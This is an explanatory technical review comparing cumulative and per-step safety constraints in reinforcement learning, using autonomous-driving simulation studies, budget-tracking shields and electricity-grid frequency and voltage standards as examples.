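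The feasible set depends on how the policy behaves. A policy that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. If a stationary obstacle is 50 m ahead, this policy will crash, while one that uses the full brakes can still stop.

Strictly speaking, an instantaneous constraint rules out the state at 30 m, because it must also hold at every later step, but it is hard to enforce. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a check that looks one step ahead first detects a problem about 2 m from the obstacle, which is 31 m too late.

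One remedy is to apply the per-step limit to the stopping margin, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. A car that keeps this margin at or above zero can always stop before reaching the obstacle. But the designer must know how well the brakes work on the current road surface and, in traffic, how other vehicles will move. The alternative is to learn from experience how likely each state is to lead to harm.

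### One limit on the trip and one on the next five steps

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines a cumulative limit with a learned check on the near future. The cumulative limit keeps the expected discounted cost below a budget $b$, where each collision or lane departure has a cost of 1.

The short-term constraint applies to the car's path over the next five steps. Hand-written rules first classify individual states as acceptable or dangerous. The rules consider speed, heading and time to collision, which is the distance to another object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A path passes if all its states are acceptable. (Hu and colleagues call such states "feasible", but this is not the feasible set defined above, because the rules classify each state separately.)

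With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s would travel only 10 m in five steps. A rule on time to collision can give an earlier warning, but a fixed threshold does not suit every speed. A car that can just stop before a stationary obstacle has a time to collision of $v/(2a)$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its braking deceleration. This is 1.7 seconds at 20 m/s and 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s, so with a 2-second threshold the warning would come early enough at 20 m/s but too late at 30 m/s.

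A neural network learns to score paths. A score $B$ of zero or less means that the path passes, and a positive score means that it fails. Training then looks for a policy that maximises

$$J_R-\lambda_l\,(J_C-b)-\lambda_s\,B$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are again the expected total reward and cost. The multipliers $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_s$ belong to the long-term and short-term constraints. They start at 0.1 and 0.5 and adjust separately, so a dangerous path incurs a penalty even if the trip's expected cost is within budget.

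Because scores can be negative, a path that passes comfortably can still compensate for one that fails. Training also counts a score of exactly zero as correct for both passing and failing paths, so a network that gave every path a zero would have no measured error. The test results suggest that the network learned something more useful than this.

### Results on unseen roads

Hu and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles random maps from straight roads, curves, intersections, roundabouts, ramps and forks. They trained on 20 maps and tested on 20 others. The roads had three lanes, with 12 other vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and each section of road had an 80% chance of containing an accident.

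The policy controlled steering and acceleration. It observed its own motion, the route ahead and the distances to objects within 50 m. The top speed was 80 km/h. A car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed stops in about 41 m, so the policy could in principle detect a stationary obstacle in time to stop. It earned reward for progress and speed, and lost reward for changing its heading or steering sharply.

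Each test consisted of ten groups of 20 drives. The success rate is the share of drives that reached the destination, so a successful drive can include collisions. The episode cost is the average number of cost points per drive.

Most of the comparisons used variants of the training algorithms PPO and TRPO, which keep each change to the policy small, and TD3, which also learns from stored past experience. The last column below is the total cost divided by the number of successful drives, because a car that gets stuck early has fewer opportunities to crash.

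| Method | What it limits | Success rate | Episode cost | Cost per successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 | 21.5 |
| PPO with a multiplier | Expected total cost | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 | 4.1 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | Expected total cost | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 1.57 ± 1.06 | 5.8 |
| Combined method, based on PPO | Expected total cost and the next five steps | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 | 1.4 |
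| TD3 with a multiplier | Expected total cost | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 9.23 ± 4.88 | 12.5 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | Expected future cost from each state | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 3.29 ± 0.50 | 4.8 |
| Safety layer | Cost of the next step | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 12.91 ± 1.10 | 17.7 |

The most informative comparison is between the combined method and PPO with a multiplier, since both use the same training algorithm and a cumulative limit. With the five-step check, the success rate was 0.91 rather than 0.63, and the episode cost was about half as high. The cumulative limit alone had made PPO safer but less likely to arrive. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower arrival rate to reduced exploration, as the policy had difficulty balancing progress against cost.

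TRPO with a multiplier had a low episode cost but completed only 27% of its drives. Its cost per successful drive was about four times that of the combined method.

### Why correcting single actions did not help

The safety layer, the clearest example of a per-step method in the table, was barely safer than PPO with no constraint. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for physical systems such as cooling plants and robots. It is a type of shield that changes each action as little as possible to keep a measured quantity within its limit.

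To do this, it predicts how the action will change that quantity over a single step:

$$c_{\text{next}}\approx c_{\text{now}}+g(s)^{\top}a$$

Here $a$ is the action, and $g(s)$ describes how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity. A neural network computes $g(s)$ from the state $s$. Suppose a car is travelling at 19.5 m/s, the limit is 20 m/s and each step lasts half a second. Each 1 m/s² of acceleration adds 0.5 m/s per step. If the policy outputs 2 m/s², the predicted speed is 20.5 m/s, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 1 m/s².

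Dalal and colleagues assumed that the measured quantities change smoothly and that adjusting one or a few actions is enough to prevent a violation. They trained the prediction model in advance on 1,000 runs of random actions per task. In their simulations, an object had to keep its distance from several boundaries, with a small extra margin to allow for inertia. The layer prevented every violation, even during training.

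The driving version in *SafeRL-Kit* departs from these conditions. Its cost is 1 when the car crashes or leaves the road and 0 otherwise. Until the last step before a crash, the cost is 0 before and after every action, so the prediction model learns that braking makes no difference. At the last step, braking at 6 m/s² for 0.1 seconds would reduce the speed by only 0.6 m/s. Zhang and colleagues also trained the prediction model alongside the policy instead of in advance.

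This probably explains much of the layer's poor result. Hu and colleagues instead say that the competing methods have higher costs because they account only for long-term safety, but that cannot be true of the safety layer, which accounts only for the next step.

The training algorithm also matters. The safety layer in *SafeRL-Kit* uses TD3, so comparing it only with PPO or TRPO is misleading. TD3 with a cumulative limit had widely varying results and an episode cost of 9.23, which is closer to the layer's 12.91. Comparing 2.56 with 12.91 therefore overstates the evidence that a cumulative limit is safer than a per-step correction.

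Feasible Actor-Critic also uses TD3 but had a much lower cost of 3.29. It limits the expected future cost from each state separately, with a penalty that depends on the state, whereas the ordinary cumulative limit averages over states. A crash 230 steps away may fit a budget of 0.1 at the start of the trip, but its discounted cost rises as the car approaches it, so a limit that also applies at those later states rules out the crash.

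Looking ahead was not enough for every method. Recovery RL, another TD3-based method, predicts the long-term risk of each action and switches to a backup policy when the risk is too high. In the same test, it had a success rate of 0.78 and an episode cost of 14.18. Hu and colleagues suggest that the backup policy took over in dangerous situations it had not learned to handle.

### Overlapping results and unequal harms

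The spreads in the table overlap for several methods. The combined method's episode cost was 1.31 ± 1.02, against 2.56 ± 0.89 for PPO with a multiplier and 1.57 ± 1.06 for TRPO with one. The ± values are standard deviations across ten groups of 20 drives, and the average over all ten is more precise than the result from any single group. If the groups are independent, the difference from PPO is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the test drives. The difference from TRPO is about half its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

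However, repeating the test does not show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the policies. Training can produce quite different policies from the same settings, so three standard errors here are weaker evidence than they would be across separately trained policies.

The five-step check doesn't guarantee safety either. It affects the policy through a penalty during training, and nothing replaces a dangerous action while the car is driving. An average of 1.31 cost points per drive is the best result in the table, but it would be unacceptable on a public road.

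Hu and colleagues also ran 50 drives in each of four difficult situations. Exact Penalty Optimization, a method from *SafeRL-Kit* with a fixed penalty weight, had the lowest cost in two of them.

| Situation | Combined method: success | Combined method: cost | Exact Penalty Optimization: success | Exact Penalty Optimization: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ramp | 100% | 0.02 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Sharp left turn | 100% | 0.12 | 52% | 0.58 |
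| Roundabout | 94% | 0.88 | 72% | 0.60 |
| Intersection | 100% | 0.64 | 86% | 0.46 |

According to Hu and colleagues, cars trained with Exact Penalty Optimization often left the lane to avoid other vehicles. They attribute the combined method's extra cost to collisions, many of which happened when another vehicle hit the car as it waited to give way. Leaving the lane and colliding each have a cost of 1, although a collision is usually worse. Giving collisions more weight would probably increase the combined method's disadvantage at roundabouts and intersections.

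With only 50 drives per situation, the differences in cost (44 points against 30 at roundabouts and 32 against 23 at intersections) could have occurred by chance. The intersection results also show that success rate is a poor measure of safety, since the combined method completed every drive there but still incurred 32 points.

### What later driving studies found

Hu and colleagues did not test the five-step check without the cumulative limit, so their results cannot show how much each contributes. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Brain-SAD*, using a different system that switches between two policies.

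The long-term policy maximises reward and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep expected cost within a limit. The short-term policy corrects single actions in an emergency. The system chooses between them by predicting the next several steps and estimating the collision risk and the uncertainty of the prediction.

In an emergency, the short-term policy calculates how hard the car must brake for each dangerous vehicle nearby:

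$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}^2}{2\,(D-D_{\min})}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $D$ the distance and $D_{\min}$ the smallest acceptable gap. The car must brake at least as hard as the largest value this expression gives, which is the stopping-distance formula solved for deceleration. With no minimum gap, a car closing at 20 m/s from 50 m away must brake at 4 m/s². From 30 m away it must brake at 6.7 m/s², which the car in the earlier example cannot do. The correction acts on one step, but unlike the safety layer in MetaDrive, it accounts for the whole stopping distance.

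Rong and colleagues simulated two scenarios at intersections without traffic lights. In the simpler scenario, the car turned left across oncoming traffic. In the harder one, it drove straight across while another car suddenly turned in from the side. They ran three rounds of 150 drives for each scenario, and the policies continued to learn during them.

| Version | Simpler intersection: drives without a collision | Harder intersection: drives without a collision | Harder intersection: time per drive |
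|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 98.7% | 97.6% | 22.3 s |
| Long-term policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% | 29.8 s |
| Long-term policy without its cost limit | 96.7% | 93.6% | 29.8 s |
| Short-term policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% | 23.3 s |
| Short-term policy without its limits | 86.7% | 82.0% | 26.4 s |

The three constrained versions ranked in the same order as in MetaDrive, with the combination best and the policy that corrects single actions worst. But the combination was only slightly safer than the cumulative limit alone. At the harder intersection, the percentages correspond to 439 and 438 collision-free drives out of 450. The combination improved speed more, finishing in about three quarters of the time.

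The table also shows that both kinds of limit reduced collisions by about 60% at the harder intersection. The braking and action limits reduced the short-term policy's collision rate from 18.0% to 6.7%, and the cost limit reduced the long-term policy's rate from 6.4% to 2.7%. The short-term policy ended with more collisions because it started with a much higher rate, so its result doesn't show that per-step limits are weak.

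Hao and colleagues tested cumulative limits on a simpler problem, in which a car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle while keeping down a running penalty for speed and for hard or abrupt braking. They compared several learned policies with the exact stopping boundary, using 15 starting combinations of distance and speed. Three methods with a cumulative limit, including PPO with a multiplier, failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. When the limit applies to an average over starting states, a policy can fail from one of them and still stay within a budget above zero.

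A fourth cumulative method, constrained policy optimization, stopped in time from all 15 states, but its running cost was on average 39.4% above the optimum. Hao and colleagues' proposed method also stopped from every state, with a running cost only 1.05% above the optimum. It learns a measure of future risk that, in its simplest form, equals $\gamma^{N}$ if the first violation is $N$ steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risk is 0.37 at 100 steps before a crash and 0.90 at 10 steps before it. The risk therefore rises gradually as a crash approaches, whereas the 0-or-1 crash cost stays at 0 until the crash itself. The risk is zero if the policy will never cause a violation, so the states with zero risk are exactly the policy's feasible set.

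This also means the two kinds of constraint can coincide. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a policy meets the cumulative limit only if it has no cost at any step it could reach. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to turn safety at every future step into a limit on the discounted total from each starting state. Their experiments used a limit of 0.1 instead of zero to avoid excessive caution. The learned penalties around obstacles grew with speed, as they should, because braking takes more distance at higher speeds.

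Even a policy that rarely crashes may leave little room to stop. At the harder intersection, Rong and colleagues' system had a median time to collision of 1.0 seconds, while the most cautious of 14 competing methods had 1.7 seconds and avoided collisions almost as often. A car that is one second from contact and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is closing at 12 m/s or less.

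## Turning a safety budget into a limit on each action

A cumulative limit with a budget of zero already works as a limit on every step. A budget above zero can also become a per-step limit, as long as that limit changes with how much of the budget the system has already used. The conversion is useful because a program can check each action against a limit before the system acts, whereas the total is known only at the end of the run.

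### The remaining budget

Let $d$ be the safety budget, $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ the budget that remains just before that step. The account starts at $\eta_0=d$ and changes after every step:

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and this is ordinary subtraction. Discounting makes later costs count for less, so the same remaining budget covers a larger cost later. If the budget is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, a cost of 1 at the first step leaves 4, which is enough for a cost of about 4.4 at the second step.

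Wachi and colleagues use this account to connect the two kinds of constraint. If no cost is negative, then for a run with steps 0 to $T$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t\le\eta_t\ \text{ for every } t=0,\dots,T$$

In words, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than what remains. To prove it, apply the update rule repeatedly, which gives

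$$\eta_{t+1}=\gamma^{-(t+1)}\left(d-\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k c_k\right)$$

The condition $c_t\le\eta_t$ is equivalent to $\eta_{t+1}\ge 0$, so it holds exactly when the running total through step $t$ is at most $d$. Because no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so it is within the budget at every step exactly when it is within the budget at the end.

The converted constraint permits the same runs as the original. The limit at the first step is the whole budget, so a designer who is worried about bursts still needs a separate cap on each step.

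Limits fixed in advance cannot replace a running total of the cost. Suppose a run has two steps and an undiscounted budget of 1. A cost of 1 is acceptable at either step if the other step incurs none, so fixed limits that allow every acceptable run must both be at least 1. But those limits would also allow a cost of 1 at both steps, which exceeds the budget.

### Costs below zero

The proof fails if safe behaviour can have a negative cost, because the running total can then exceed the budget and come back down. With an undiscounted budget of 5, a cost of 6 followed by a cost of −2 gives an acceptable total of 4, but the per-step check rejects the run because the first step costs more than the 5 that remains. Any run that passes every check still ends within the budget. A policy can therefore use negative costs to make room for later costs, but it cannot exceed the budget first and make up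 for it afterwards.

This stricter rule is the right one for a fuel tank, because a car cannot drive on fuel that it will buy later. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study constraints that keep the running total within the budget at every step, with probability 1. In their example, the cost is the fuel that a vehicle burns on each road, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling has a negative cost.

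When later good behaviour does make up for earlier harm, the check would be needlessly strict. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, handle such cases with a running total that can be positive or negative. Violations raise the total, and steps that meet the limit with room to spare lower it. While the total is below zero, small violations carry no penalty. Above zero, the penalty rate for further violations grows with the total, up to a fixed maximum, and the system earns a matching bonus for bringing the total back down.

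Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the accumulated violation over $T$ steps grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for problems with finitely many states and actions. A learner that runs 100 times as long may accumulate about 10 times as much violation, but only a tenth as much per step. The guarantee is about the average, so the total can still be over the limit at any particular time.

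### Letting the policy see its balance

An ordinary policy chooses its action based only on the state of its surroundings. Two runs can reach the same state with different amounts of the safety budget left, and the policy treats them the same way. McMahan and Zhu prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because it must either be cautious in both cases or risk exceeding the budget.

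State augmentation solves this by adding the remaining budget to the state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also changes the training objective. The system receives its usual task reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, but once the budget is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. In theory the penalty is infinite, and any policy that avoids it keeps every run within the budget with probability 1. In practice the penalty is finite, such as 200 in a test with a simulated double pendulum. Standard training algorithms can then solve the problem without a Lagrange multiplier.

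In the pendulum test, Sootla and colleagues compared this method with two that limit the average cost. Those two met their limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and concentrating on the task from others, and a few of their runs resembled those of a policy with no constraint. The augmented policy had the best overall results. In a harder navigation task, a few of its runs still exceeded the budget, and a few others stayed safe but did badly at the task.

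Sootla and colleagues also removed the remaining budget from the state while keeping the penalty. The pendulum policy then left much of its budget unused and did worse at its task, as one would expect without information about the remaining budget. In a simpler test where every run started from nearly the same position, removing this information did little harm because the remaining budget at a given time was similar in every run. With augmentation, training on random budgets between 5 and 100 also produced a single policy that people could use with different budgets afterwards.

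Finding the best policy under a strict budget can take far more computation than under an expected one. McMahan and Zhu show that the strict problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The strict problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and costs known in advance, so no known method solves every case quickly. It becomes manageable when costs take only a few values, because the total cost so far then has few possible values too. However, the best policy under a strict budget never needs to choose at random, unlike the best policy under an expected one.

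### Affordable actions that lead to dead ends

An action may fit within the remaining budget and still leave the system without an allowed next action. Suppose a vehicle with 5 units left takes a road that uses 3 and arrives at a junction where every exit uses at least 4. It has only 2 units left, so every exit would exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that step-by-step checks are enough if an action that uses none of the budget is always available.

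Otherwise, the check must account for future costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) permits an action only if the remaining budget covers the action's cost plus the lowest further cost that any policy could achieve. This extends the feasible set from the driving examples, because whether a state is safe now also depends on the remaining budget.

Their rule guarantees safety if every action has a predictable outcome. If outcomes are random, the least further cost is only an average. For example, an action with no immediate cost might lead with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one where a further cost of at least 8 is unavoidable. Ignoring discounting, the least expected further cost is 4, so the rule allows a system with a budget of 5 to take the action. Half the time, the system will then exceed its budget by at least 3.

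Brahmanage and Kumar therefore set the balance after each step to the lowest expected cost achievable from the new state, plus the slack the action left. In the example the slack is 1, so the balance becomes 9 after the bad outcome and 1 after the good one. The average is still 5, and the expected total stays within the budget, but a single run can now cost 9. In a simulated grid world, this method matched the best possible policy when moves were predictable and earned slightly less reward when they were random.

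### Limits on an expected total

For constraints in expectation, the converted limit is weaker than it looks. Wachi and colleagues show that the expected total is within the budget exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\mathbb{E}[\eta_t]\quad\text{for every step } t$$

The right-hand side varies with the policy, because the expected balance depends on how much of the budget the policy tends to use earlier. With an undiscounted budget of 5, the limit at the second step is 1 for a policy that uses 4 on average at the first step, and 4 for a policy that uses 1. The designer therefore cannot set these limits before training, although the survey presents the result as a special case of a problem whose limits the designer sets in advance.

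The condition also limits only averages over runs, so a program cannot use it to approve or reject a single action. Wachi and colleagues derive a stronger result for budgets that must hold with probability 1, showing that they are equivalent to requiring $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step with probability 1. The limit $\eta_t$ still varies from run to run, but the system can calculate it from its own record of costs.

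### Zero budgets and the chance of any violation

You can write any per-step limit as a budget of zero. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) assigns a cost of 1 to each step that breaks the limit and 0 to every other step, and requires the undiscounted total to be at most zero. Because these costs are never negative, a limit of zero on the expected total is just as strict.

If the budget is small but above zero, the same 0-or-1 cost limits the chance that a run contains any violation. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as Boole's inequality. For steps 0 to $T$, Wachi and colleagues use it to show that

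$$P(\text{any violation})\le\sum_{t=0}^{T}P(\text{violation at step } t)=\mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}]$$

A limit of 0.05 on the expected number of violations per run ensures that at most 5% of runs contain a violation. The total must be undiscounted, because discounting would give late violations less weight and let more of them fit within the budget.

The bound can be very loose because violations often come in clusters. If 1% of runs contain 50 violations each and the rest contain none, the expected number of violations per run is 0.5, which is 50 times the probability of any violation. This policy would satisfy a designer who accepts violations in 5% of runs, but it exceeds a budget of 0.05 expected violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the limit on the probability as a separate constraint. Limiting a suitable cumulative cost can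 guarantee that this constraint holds, but the two limits are not equivalent.

### A shield that paces its spending

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a budget into stricter per-step limits. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps. In a run of $T$ steps numbered from 0, the basic threshold is

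$$\tau_t=\frac{\eta_t}{T-t}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the undiscounted remaining budget. (The published formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The shield multiplies this threshold by a factor between 0 and 1, which is lower when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If the policy's proposed action costs more than the threshold, the shield replaces it with a fallback action.

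This pacing keeps the total within the budget. At least one step always remains, so each step's threshold is never more than the remaining budget, and a step that stays within its threshold cannot exceed that budget. Tomashevskiy's own theorem instead assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, which need not be true. With a budget of 10 and ten steps that use none of it, the thresholds rise from 1 to 10 and add up to about 29.

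By the same arithmetic, the basic threshold can fall only if a step costs more than its threshold allowed. If $n$ steps remain and the next one costs at most $\eta_t/n$, at least $\eta_t(n-1)/n$ is left for the other $n-1$ steps, or at least $\eta_t/n$ per step. So as long as the shield works as intended, all tightening comes from the traffic factor. This contradicts Tomashevskiy's statement that the shield tightens as costs accumulate.

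Pacing is much stricter than the original budget when costs are all-or-nothing. Suppose each violation costs 1, the budget is 2, and the run has ten steps. The budget alone would permit two violations at any points in the run.

| Steps left | Basic threshold | May a step cost 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | No |
| 5 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.67 | No |
| 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.0, or 1.0 after a violation | Yes |

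Ignoring the small constant in the denominator, the shield permits no violation until two steps remain and then permits one at each. With the constant, the threshold at two steps is just under 1, so only the last step can contain a violation and half the budget is unusable. It is hard to think of a driving task where violations should be acceptable only at the end. In practice, the shield avoids much of this problem by using a graded cost, which rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles.

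All these guarantees assume that some fallback action meets the threshold in every state the system reaches. The shield picks the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk, but that risk may still be too high. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time, no action meets a strict threshold. The guarantees also depend on correct predictions of cost.

### Results in four driving simulations

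Tomashevskiy tested the shield on simulated merging, highway driving, intersections and a racetrack. Each had four settings, from stable traffic to traffic whose density and behaviour changed strongly. The same policy drove with and without the shield. It was trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each available action.

| Simulation | Collision rate without the shield | Collision rate with the shield |
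|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

The shield cut the average collision rate by about 92% and reduced collisions in all 16 combinations of simulation and setting. Some individual results are erratic, however. Without the shield, the merging car had a lower collision rate in the most changeable traffic (0.0254) than in stable traffic (0.1000). The shielded car also came closer to other vehicles or road boundaries than the unshielded car in 15 of the 16 combinations, even though the shield is meant to reduce proximity. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively.

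The policy without the shield had no safety constraint, so the tests show that this shield is much safer than no protection, but they do not compare cumulative with per-step training. They also do not compare the shield with one that has a fixed threshold, so the budget calculation may have contributed little. The reported measures cover only safety, so they don't show how much the shield slowed the car or kept it from reaching its destination.

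A companion paper, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), includes a fixed constraint among the baselines for its adaptive system. The adaptive system combines a budget-based threshold with limits that change with traffic forecasts and with how quickly the system can adapt. The paper uses only the merging task, with strong changes in traffic.

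| Version | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraint | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed constraint alone achieved 98% of the total reduction in violations. Adaptation then removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but lowered reward by 8%. Because the adaptive version combines three mechanisms, this comparison does not show how much the budget threshold contributed. The comparison also does not include a policy trained under a cumulative constraint.

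### Budgets that resist splitting

Sun and colleagues object that it often makes no sense to divide a budget among moments. In their example, a video game player can survive a certain number of attacks before losing. No single second has its own share of an attack, and a hit does the same damage whenever it comes.

The objection applies to fixed shares and also to pacing, which would forbid the first hit until late in the game. It does not apply to tracking the remaining budget, as a health bar does, because the player can take a hit at any time while enough health remains. Pacing makes more sense when harm depends on how quickly costs accumulate, as when heat builds up in a building.

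Pacing also requires the number of remaining steps, but many systems have no fixed end. The companion paper allows an estimate of future exposure to replace that number. If the estimate is always 10, each step may use a tenth of what is left. The system then never exceeds the budget, but if it uses its full share every time, only 35% of the budget remains after ten steps and 12% after twenty. A system that runs indefinitely under a single undiscounted budget must eventually draw almost nothing from it, unless safe behaviour earns credit or the budget is renewed at intervals.

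## Electricity grids, where fast and slow limits coexist

A grid runs indefinitely, so its operators cannot use one safety budget for its whole life. European voltage rules renew an allowance every week, and North American balancing rules use a rolling 12-month average in which helpful behaviour earns credit. Both also set direct limits over shorter periods, because some quantities can cause harm within seconds while others take hours.

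### When a cumulative limit is acceptable

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that most constraints in a power system must hold at every instant, including most limits on power flow, generator output and battery charge. They accept cumulative limits for planning, storage and load scheduling, where brief local deviations do no harm if the long-term average stays safe. Some voltage and line limits can also be violated temporarily.

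According to the review, researchers choose the cumulative form because it simplifies strict limits, focuses on long-term safety, and avoids short-sighted decisions. A controller that considers only the present might, for example, empty a battery in the afternoon and have nothing left for the evening peak. The first reason is that training becomes easier, which does not help a power line withstand an overload. Su and colleagues warn that cumulative constraints may miss some safety requirements, but consider them much better than no constraints.

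Load scheduling shows where the cumulative form works well. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated grid tasks for reinforcement learning, lets some customers postpone part of their demand, but they must use the postponed energy within a fixed number of steps. A water heater that stays off at six o'clock, for example, can compensate by running at eight. If the controller cuts demand without postponing it, the customer never gets that energy back.

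### Frequency: seconds to a blackout, a year to a score

North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, or 60 Hz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Before any controller responds, it falls at a rate of about

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $\Delta P$ is the missing power as a share of the generators' capacity. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy of the spinning machines could supply their full rated power. If $H$ is 4 seconds and 5% of the power suddenly disappears, the frequency falls by 0.375 Hz per second, or 1 Hz in less than three seconds. After a fall of that size, automatic relays disconnect customers to keep the remaining generators running. Extra generation an hour later cannot undo the blackout, so the emergency limit must hold at every instant.

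A frequency error of a few hundredths of a hertz is usually harmless, and grid rules treat it much more leniently. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001-2) applies to the organisations that balance supply and demand in each area. It has two requirements, one on a long-run average and one on consecutive minutes.

Both use the area control error, which is roughly the amount by which an area's net exports exceed their schedule, with a correction for frequency. Let $e$ be this error averaged over one minute and converted into hertz, and let $\Delta f$ be the average frequency error in the same minute. The minute's score is

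$$x=\frac{e\,\Delta f}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a target that differs between grids. It is 0.018 Hz for the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of eastern North America. The first requirement is that the average of $x$ over 12 months is at most 1. (NERC states it as a percentage, $(2-\text{average})\times 100\%$, which must be at least 100%.)

The score is positive when an area makes the frequency error worse, for example by producing too little while the frequency is low. If the area produces too much at such a time, it helps the grid and the score is negative. Negative scores can therefore offset positive ones in the average. For example, one minute with a score of 19 and nine minutes with scores of −1 have an average of 1.

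The second requirement limits the area control error to $(3\varepsilon)^2/\Delta f$, in hertz, so the limit tightens as the frequency moves away from its target. Multiplying by $\Delta f$ shows that an area exceeds this limit exactly when $x$ is above 9. An area may exceed it for at most 30 consecutive minutes. The two requirements both limit $x$, but each rules out patterns that the other allows. In the table below, every minute not mentioned has a score of zero.

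| Pattern over a year | Average score | Longest time above 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 100 for 30 minutes, once | 0.006 | 30 minutes | Meets both |
| Score of 10 for 31 minutes, once | 0.0006 | 31 minutes | Fails the second |
| Score of 100 for 30 of every 31 minutes | 96.8 | 30 minutes | Fails the first |
| Score of 2 all year | 2 | None | Fails the first |

The first row shows that even the two requirements together permit very poor control for half an hour. NERC grades violations of the second requirement only by how long they last, from "lower" for up to 45 minutes to "severe" for more than 75. Since all the scores use one-minute averages, faster automatic controls must handle a sudden loss of power. The yearly average serves a different purpose, since the monthly reports help reveal trends that may indicate poor control, according to NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control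 Performance Standard Background Document* (2013).

An earlier version of the standard, NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (2005), had a looser second requirement, that 90% of the ten-minute averages in a month stay within a fixed bound. An area could therefore spend 72 hours of a 30-day month outside the bound, even consecutively. NERC later replaced this rule with the limit on consecutive minutes.

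### Voltage: a weekly allowance inside an outer limit

Voltage can fall almost instantly when a large motor starts or a short circuit occurs. The harm depends on how far it falls and for how long. A motor's torque is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 90% of its normal voltage a motor has only 81% of its normal torque. Markiewicz and Klajn (2004), in *Standard EN 50160*, explain that running for long at this voltage can overload a motor until its thermal protection stops it. Even a short dip can trip the protection unnecessarily. Too much voltage also does gradual damage. At 10% above the network's design voltage, an incandescent lamp lasts only about a quarter of its normal life.

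The European standard EN 50160 judges the supply by its ten-minute averages, of which there are 1,008 in a week. CEER (2016), the Council of European Energy Regulators, lists these limits from the 2010 edition:

| Network | Limit on a share of the averages | Limit on every average |
|---|---|---|
| Low voltage, which supplies homes | 95% within 10% of nominal | At most 15% below or 10% above nominal |
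| Medium voltage | 99% no more than 10% above the reference voltage, and 99% no more than 10% below | Within 15% of the reference voltage |

The edition published as BSI's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2025) lists no significant change to these limits.

Under the weekly limit, a home may have up to 50 ten-minute averages outside the 10% range, a total of 8 hours and 20 minutes. Perfect voltage for the rest of the week does not increase this number, and all 50 can occur in one night. The outer limit allows no average above 110% or below 85% of nominal, so all 50 must be between 85% and 90%.

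The outer limit is weaker than a strict per-step constraint. EVS's draft standard *prEN 50160* states that a supply can be expected to exceed the stated values on a few occasions. It also excludes abnormal conditions, such as exceptional weather and power shortages caused by external events, when large deviations are most likely.

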